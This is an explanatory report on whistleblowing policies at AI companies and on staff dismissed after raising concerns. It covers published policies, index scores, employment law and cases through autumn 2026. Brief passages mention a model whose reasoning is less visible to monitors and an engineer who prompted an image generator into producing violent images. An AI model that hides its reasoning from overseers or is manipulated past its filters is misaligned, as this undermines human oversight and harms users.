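In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic published a policy that December and revised it in early 2026, but the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

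If Ruth's company had a policy like this one, she could report it for skipping a test that its safety rules required. But if the company had followed its rules and she thought they were too weak, she would have no breach to report. One of the private policies might protect her, though an applicant deciding whether to take the job couldn't check.

Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP. In December 2025 that was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. A complaint about him would go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Under the 2024 version of the RSP, the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance. An informal conversation about a possible breach does not trigger an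 investigation, so Ruth would need to make clear that she was filing a report.

Anthropic also protects people who refuse work that they believe would breach the RSP. This is more generous than section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects a refusal only if the work really would have been illegal. OpenAI protects staff who refuse to take part in misconduct, including a breach of company policy, but it's unclear whether this covers an employee who turns out to be wrong. Neither company promises to protect someone who refuses to work on a release that is lawful and follows its policies.

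The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic full marks for explaining how staff can report to outside authorities and for protecting reports to external AI safety bodies. It gave the company zero for protecting disclosures to the media, even after other channels have failed or when the public is in imminent danger.

### What other companies disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct bans retaliation and covers contractors, and Google also has internal policies that outsiders can't read. In late 2025, Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its whistleblowing policies covered safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators.

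Meta publishes a code of conduct and a harassment policy, but its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available only to staff and others the policy covers. In 2026 Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI dangers, including anonymously. All such reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer, among others, even if Ruth were reporting that he had rushed a release.

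Nasdaq requires every company it lists to publish a code of conduct that protects people who report questionable behaviour. The rule applies to Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and any other AI company that lists its shares there.

xAI has not published its policy. In late 2025 it told the institute that the policy covered violations of law, but it did not select any of the other options, such as breaches of the company's own safety framework. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity. The following year, it didn't answer the survey.

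The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy or much detail. Alibaba's code of ethics bans retaliation. The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### How the Future of Life Institute scored the policies

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from the EU Whistleblower Directive and two sets of international guidelines, and added some that are specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and companies' answers to its survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026, and gave a zero wherever it had no information.

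| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring, training and audits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

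The gap between the top four companies and the rest is informative, at least about what they disclose, but the order of the top three is not. The institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly promises it. A ten on that point would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Some category averages also don't match the scores they summarise. Google, for instance, received a ten on all four AI safety points, but its average for the category is nine. An average of ten would have put Google first, with an overall score of 5.8.

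The scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. The institute judged Anthropic on a published policy with a narrow scope, and Google mostly on what Google said about policies that outsiders cannot read. Companies may describe their own policies generously. In the late-2025 survey, OpenAI answered that it fully protected disclosures to external parties, which the question defined to include accredited journalists. It added a note that its policy protected disclosures to government agencies. Anthropic gave the same answer about its private policy, and a few months later its published policy scored zero for media disclosures. The answer and the score may concern different documents, but outsiders cannot tell.

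As another reason for caution about Google's score, AIWI cites an evaluation of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which placed Google in the bottom three.

These scores measure only what companies promise. The institute assessed companies' records on dissent separately, and warned that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined its reasonable policy score. A panel of seven outside experts then graded each company's overall governance, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

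### Why companies keep their policies private

In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 people and organisations have signed. Its open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy.
- **Level 1:** the company publishes the policy, including who it protects, how investigations work and whether staff can enforce it.
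- **Level 2:** the company also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of whistleblowers later left.

AIWI's campaign table lists only OpenAI at Level 1, although in December 2025 AIWI described Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish its policy. No company has reached Level 2. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 even if the figures it published showed that it treats whistleblowers badly.

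Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". Most staff policies apply only to staff, and other companies have still published theirs. Before Anthropic published its policy, it said only that it expected to share more soon. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when a journalist asked whether they would be willing to publish theirs, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but AIWI declined to name the company.

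AI companies' usual argument about whistleblowing is that it could expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied on this ground against laws containing whistleblower protections. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it argues could harm national security. That is a reason to limit what employees may disclose and to whom, but a poor reason to hide the policy itself, because a competitor could learn nothing about how to build a model from a list of reporting channels and deadlines.

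A company may have a better reason to keep its policy private, one it is reluctant to give. Critics can compare a public policy with the company's conduct, and lawyers can quote it. OpenAI published first and received thirteen recommendations, while its more secretive competitors avoided that scrutiny. AIWI acknowledged the problem and wrote that the flaws it found did not show that OpenAI's system was weaker than the others.

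Keeping these policies secret also affects staff. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically found out if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Even so, an employee can read a public policy at home without anyone at work knowing.

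### Can an employee enforce the promise?

Suppose Ruth's company has a policy like OpenAI's. She tells Compliance that the model is dangerous, and the company fires her for it. If a statute protects her report, she can sue under it. If none does, she might argue that the policy is part of her employment contract and that the company broke it.

That argument failed in New York in *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001). A dismissed employee relied on the company manual's promise not to punish people for reporting misconduct. The state's highest court ruled against him because the manual also contained a disclaimer that it was not a contract. California's courts are more willing to find an implied promise in a company's policies and practices. But in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the state's supreme court indicated that such a promise generally can't override an at-will agreement the employee has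 signed.

AIWI notes that nothing in OpenAI's policy makes its promises binding beyond what the law already requires. The policy also doesn't state that some of those promises may be voluntary. Ruth could read that OpenAI "strictly prohibits" retaliation and reasonably assume that she could sue the company for it.

The policy may still help an employee who has a claim under a statute. If the company promised to investigate fairly but fired her before anyone had looked at her report, her lawyer could use that as evidence of pretext. But the company might withhold records of how it handled the report by claiming they are confidential legal advice, and OpenAI's policy doesn't rule this out.

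A company could easily bind itself by putting the ban on retaliation in each employment contract, with an exception to the at-will clause and a right to compensation. It could also include the ban in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. California could then probably fine it for retaliating, but the money would not go to Ruth.

### Who reviews the company's decision?

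At OpenAI, Compliance coordinates reviews of safety concerns with subject experts. This improves on the 2024 policy, which gave a larger role to the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. However, AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives. In misconduct cases, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, but the investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", which gives a manager some influence over the result.

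Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps run the policy and also receives reports that the company has broken it. If Ruth reported that her company had skipped a safety test, and the officer had agreed to skip it, her report would be about him and so would go to the president, but she might not know he was involved.

None of the nine companies scored any points for checking on whistleblowers for at least a year after an investigation. The institute gave Google five points out of ten for letting people appeal the outcome, and no other company scored any. An appeal to independent directors would work much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions.

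Published results would help outsiders judge whether these policies work. Microsoft publishes annual whistleblowing statistics, and a 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published some whistleblowing data. All nine AI companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, though this may partly reflect what they chose to disclose. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. It has also informally given the evaluator METR some information about how staff use its reporting system.

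If a small company reported that one member of its biology team had complained of retaliation, colleagues could probably work out who it was. To protect that person's identity, the company could combine several years of figures or leave out the team's name.

### What happens when the safety policy is weakened?

How far a company protects people who report breaches of its safety policy depends on what that safety policy requires. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic changed its commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

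Suppose Ruth's company has promised to stop training a model if it can help build a biological weapon and the required safeguards are not ready. In January, she finds that the company has kept training such a model, and she can report a breach. In February, the company changes the promise to apply only if its competitors also stop, and they don't. In March, she finds the company doing the same with another model. The danger is the same, but under a policy like Anthropic's, she no longer has a breach to report.

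Companies need to revise their safety rules as they learn more, and changing a rule openly is different from secretly breaking it. A board may have carefully concluded that the old rule did more harm than good. But an employee who thinks the board was wrong is the kind of objector who needs protection, because she can't accuse anyone of breaking the rules.

Under OpenAI's broader definition, Ruth could still report the second model as an AI safety concern, because she doesn't need to show that the company broke its Preparedness Framework, which it began rewriting in August 2026. But OpenAI protects refusals only if the work is misconduct. If the new framework were weaker and permitted the work, she could complain about it, but she probably wouldn't be protected if she refused to do it.

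A company can also weaken the anti-retaliation policy itself. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company promised its managers job security for as long as its business plan allowed, then withdrew the promise. The California Supreme Court held that an employer can end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned. So even if Ruth's lawyers persuaded a court that the ban on retaliation was a contract, the company could probably withdraw it for future reports by giving staff reasonable notice.

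## What has happened to AI staff who objected?

Some AI staff who objected to their employer's research or products lost their jobs soon afterwards. Their employers usually cited leaks, misconduct or poor performance, and no court is known to have ruled after a trial on whether any of those reasons was a pretext. Other objectors kept their jobs or won changes, and some resigned to speak freely.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

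Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with colleagues about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, absorbed biases from their training text, and produced text so fluent that people might think the models understood it. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it.

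Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and on what grounds. She told her managers that she would agree a date to leave if they would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues that their work on it was pointless. On 2 December 2020, Google replied that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her.

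Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant studies and that Gebru had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks. Colleagues replied that nearly half of Google's research papers were approved with a day's notice or less. If they were right, the complaint about short notice looks more like a pretext.

But Gebru would have struggled to sue over the paper, because it warned of risks and did not accuse Google of breaking the law. She might have had a better claim over the email, because US law protects employees who complain of discrimination at work. She does not appear to have sued. Her case also shows the danger of giving an ultimatum. If Ruth, the invented safety tester, tells her manager that she will leave unless the company delays a release, the company can call her dismissal a resignation.

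Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and reportedly used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter in support of Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company. Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures but did not publish the findings of its internal review. The paper came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

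### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

Chatterjee managed a Google team that tested whether the company could sell a new chip design method, which used AI to decide where to place a chip's components. In April 2020, Google researchers published a paper that described the method's layouts as "superhuman or comparable" to existing ones.

Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) gives his account of what happened next. Google disputes his case, but he swore to the complaint under penalty of perjury, and it quotes many internal emails.

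His team found that simulated annealing, a much older technique, matched or beat Google's method. In a separate comparison, Google's method beat commercial tools on 13 of 20 chip sections. But Google's developers needed eight versions of the method to get those wins, and had tuned them to the sections. The commercial tools ran on default settings, and about a third of one tool's runs failed for reasons no one identified.

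At the time, Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with the maker of one of those tools. In October 2020, Chatterjee told managers that Google could face fraud charges if it kept claiming to business partners that its method was better. He later said that Google was also misleading its shareholders.

Some of his superiors took his side. That November, Eli Collins, a vice-president, wrote in an email that he saw "a skeptical researcher rationally worried about the negative consequences of overselling a key partner". Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for "making uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional tone. Google also lowered Chatterjee's performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year. In November 2021, a second internal investigation cleared him of breaking company policy, but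 Google kept the warning.

*Nature* had published a version of the original paper in June 2021. Chatterjee and three colleagues then wrote a reply with their own results. On 23 March 2022, a Google committee refused to let them publish it. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board, and Google fired him. The complaint dates the dismissal to 23 May, but he had already sued by then, so this is probably an error for 23 March. He also alleges that Google denied one of his co-authors a promotion, partly for spending too much time on the reply.

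Google's explanation for firing Chatterjee is unusual because it overlaps with activity the law may protect. He says the company has admitted in a court declaration that it disciplined and fired him for raising concerns about fraud. If so, he doesn't need to show a hidden motive. The case would depend on whether he had reasonable cause to suspect fraud, and on whether Google could show that it acted because of how he raised his concerns rather than the concerns themselves, as the London bank did when Ms Kong sued it.

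Google told the court that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Apotex had said much the same about Nancy Olivieri's warnings. According to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), Judge Frederick Chung rejected Google's argument in a tentative ruling in July 2023 and let the whistleblower and wrongful termination claims proceed. He reasoned that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct.

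A ruling at that stage means only that Chatterjee would have a case if his allegations were true. There appear to be no reports of a trial, later ruling or settlement. *Nature* investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum but did not retract it. That supports Google on the science, but it doesn't decide the lawsuit, because a whistleblower's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong.

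Gebru and Chatterjee each fell out with Google over a research paper. Chatterjee was in a better position to sue because he had told his managers that the company was deceiving its own shareholders and a customer.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He says human resources gave him a warning for doing so.

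OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the "leak" was a document about future safety measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive first and that colleagues often shared documents this way. He also says the company told him the security memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

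If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is right, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. That would help him only if the law protected the memo, and in 2024 it probably didn't, because weak security is not in itself illegal. SB 53 would protect such a memo only if the weakness created a catastrophic risk or broke the act's own safety rules. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit it much better, because it covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

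No law discussed so far would clearly protect Aschenbrenner for consulting the outside researchers. Under the contributing-factor test, though, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for that alone. That would be hard if other employees had shared similar documents without being punished.

He does not appear to have sued. He started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Losing a job at an AI company need not ruin someone's career, but few dismissed engineers could expect to do so well.

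### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, kept his job after taking his concerns much further outside the company than Aschenbrenner had. In December 2023, he was testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that he could get it to produce violent and sexualised pictures and reported this internally. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the product.

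When he got no satisfactory answer, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did. He then wrote to US senators and Washington state's attorney general. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and made the letters public.

Microsoft said it had looked into Jones's reports and that his techniques did not bypass its safety filters. After CNBC reproduced some of his results, the company blocked several of the prompts he had identified. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) write in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the tool without significant changes. Jones had wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and change its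 age rating.

He still worked at Microsoft when he published the letters, and no dismissal has been reported since. Publicity may have helped him, because firing him that week would have looked like retaliation. Copilot Designer's public release may also have helped, because he could show people what was wrong with it without revealing a secret. Ruth can't do that with a model her company hasn't released.

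### Robert Gruendel and an engineer at xAI

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", and that Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", as quoted in Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

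He also says the company asked him to present its safety plan to two potential investors, who then invested. Figure then changed the plan, and he warned his superiors not to weaken it, according to an account of the lawsuit published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Figure fired him in the same month as a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion, fifteen times its value in early 2024. Figure denies his allegations and says it fired him for poor performance.

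Gruendel's concerns fit existing law better than most warnings about AI do. If a company shows investors a safety plan and then abandons it, it may have misled them. A robot that could injure staff is also a workplace hazard, and California protects employees who complain about such hazards. No ruling in Gruendel's case appears to have been reported.

In June 2026, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI filed a similar lawsuit in California state court. He claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads an AI safety think tank. No decision appears to have been reported in this case either.

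### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" that could produce erotica. Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed it inside the company and raised concerns about child safety. The Currency reports that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. According to TechSpot, the colleague had made the accusation himself.

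Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She does not appear to have sued. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove this dismissal was retaliation, and that this difficulty by itself discourages other employees from speaking up.

An outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and what OpenAI had done about similar complaints. The company owes the colleague privacy, which is a fair reason not to publish this. It would also have been wrong to ignore a genuine complaint of discrimination just because the accused person had criticised a product. But the same secrecy would protect a company that had invented or exaggerated the complaint.

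Any claim would also depend on what she told her managers. Section 1102.5 might protect her if she warned them that adult mode would break a law on children's access to sexual material, but probably not if she said only that the product would harm people.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands of them objected together to Project Maven, a programme in which the company was helping the Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

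In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

A smaller group of nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government work, and managers postponed it, Bloomberg reported at the time. Punishing the engineers would have hurt the company, because it could not quickly replace their skills and their colleagues admired them.

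The law probably did not protect any of these people from retaliation for objecting. The contract was legal, and the National Labor Relations Act covers joint protests about working conditions, which generally do not include the military use of a product. The protesters relied on their numbers and on Google's need to keep them.

That kind of protection can disappear. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said the fired employees had disrupted work, but some of them said they had only watched. Occupying an office is a more serious step than signing a letter, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. In February 2025, Google also dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it.

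### Resigning in order to speak

Resigning is a crude substitute for legal protection, because a company can't fire someone who has already left. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, and OpenAI disbanded his former team.

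Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In an X post viewed more than 125 million times, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

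Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would start doing so as the pressure grew. Whistleblower law would have given him little protection even if he had stayed, because he had no incident to report and was objecting to what the whole industry was doing. He wanted AI companies to coordinate, and perhaps to pause work on making models more capable.

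According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee felt able to agree with Coxon without resigning first, though a new recruit might not be able to do the same safely.

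Resignation has serious drawbacks for everyone else. Suppose Ruth, an employee worried about a model's test result, resigns two weeks before its release. She can tell the public that she is worried, but her confidentiality agreement still covers the result. She also loses access to the next model, and her replacement may be less willing to argue. Her managers no longer face their most persistent critic, and they didn't have to justify firing her.

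Many people can't afford to resign. Researchers who left over safety in the past had typically worked for years and already owned their equity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon was unusual in leaving before his Anthropic equity vested. An employee on a work visa who resigns also risks having to leave the country.

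Old contracts may also still bind former staff. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, published a book criticizing the company in 2025. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that at a London event later that year, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

### The reasons companies give

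| Person | Time between objection and dismissal | Company's stated reason | Known court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Days | She had offered to resign, and her email was unfit for a manager | No known lawsuit |
| Mitchell | Weeks | Taking confidential files | No known lawsuit |
| Chatterjee | Apparently the same day he said he would go to the board | Baseless fraud claims and an unprofessional tone | A judge tentatively let his claims proceed in 2023 |
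| Aschenbrenner | Months | Leaking | No known lawsuit |
| Gruendel | Days | Poor performance | None |
| Beiermeister | Weeks | Sexual discrimination | No known lawsuit |

The short gaps are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. An employee who senses that her manager is about to fire her may put her concerns in writing for the first time, and both sides of a conflict tend to escalate at the same time. Gruendel may benefit from California's 90-day presumption if it covers his complaints, but Figure could rebut it with genuine evidence of poor performance.

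Companies often accuse objectors of mishandling information. Google did so with Mitchell, and OpenAI with Aschenbrenner. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing Balesni, Korbak and Wang in autumn 2026. AI companies need strict rules because they have secrets worth stealing. But someone who thinks her managers are wrong will naturally want to keep a copy of the evidence and ask an outside expert whether she has misunderstood it, and either step may break those rules.

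All the dismissed employees in the table had raised their concerns internally before they lost their jobs. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before they approached the press. These cases therefore offer little evidence that staff get into trouble mainly by going to journalists too soon.

Courts have decided very little. Some objectors probably had no legal claim, because the danger they described broke no law. Others may have had a claim but decided it wasn't worth several years and the legal fees. Arbitration would keep a dispute out of public view, and many lawsuits end in a settlement. Even Trevor Murray, who won a jury verdict against UBS and lost it on appeal, settled rather than go through a second trial. None of the lawsuits here has a publicly reported settlement, but a case with no further news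 may have ended in one. The company might pay a large sum without admitting anything, and the employee might promise not to discuss it, so former colleagues would never learn whether the employee had been right.

### Who never becomes a public case

These cases can't show how often AI companies retaliate. Newspapers are unlikely to report on a tester whose manager listened to her and delayed a release, so public cases make companies look more hostile to objectors than they are. An employee fired for a good reason may also find it useful to call herself a whistleblower.

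Other omissions make companies look better than they are. Someone who lost a promotion after an argument about safety may never be sure why, and someone who signed a severance agreement may have promised not to discuss what happened. The list above includes almost no contractors or junior staff and consists mostly of managers and well-known researchers. Their reputations interested journalists, and most could expect to find other work.

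Almost every account here is also disputed. People generally agree that the company dismissed the employee after she objected, but disagree about why. The evidence that would settle this is mostly in the companies' internal messages and personnel files. Chatterjee's complaint is the only source here that quotes such records at length, and Chatterjee chose which emails to quote.

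## Would the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 be protected?

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. California law may protect some of what they told OpenAI's leaders, depending on what they said, but it probably doesn't protect what they told outside evaluators. Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

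### Their work and their objections

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper on "chain of thought", the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. People can read these notes to see why a model is doing something, and the paper argued that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author.

The following summer, staff at AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing less down, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it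 with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Wang was mainly concerned that AI development was moving too fast. According to the letter the three later wrote, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced work so that safety research can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

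Balesni and Korbak also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs, and Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt over OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

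### The leak inquiry and the phones

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three also deny being the publication's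 source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages unless the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether OpenAI's requests were legal would therefore depend on what evidence already connected each researcher to the suspected leak.

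| | The reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | The same |
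| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not said publicly what else they did. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

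OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little publicly. A detailed account could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect, invade the researchers' privacy or weaken its position in a lawsuit. But OpenAI could give the researchers more detail privately, and they say it hasn't.

### The October letter and later events

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and others. They wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and top executives. According to the commentator thezvi, who quotes the letter, they also wanted clear rules for working with these organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting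 lines now are".

An unnamed OpenAI research leader had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. The next day, OpenAI repeated publicly that it had dismissed the three researchers after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

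Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

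On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The suit concerns OpenAI's testing and could not get anyone reinstated.

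No lawsuit by the researchers had been reported by early December. They generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and the public might never hear of an arbitration claim or a confidential complaint to an agency.

### Were they covered employees?

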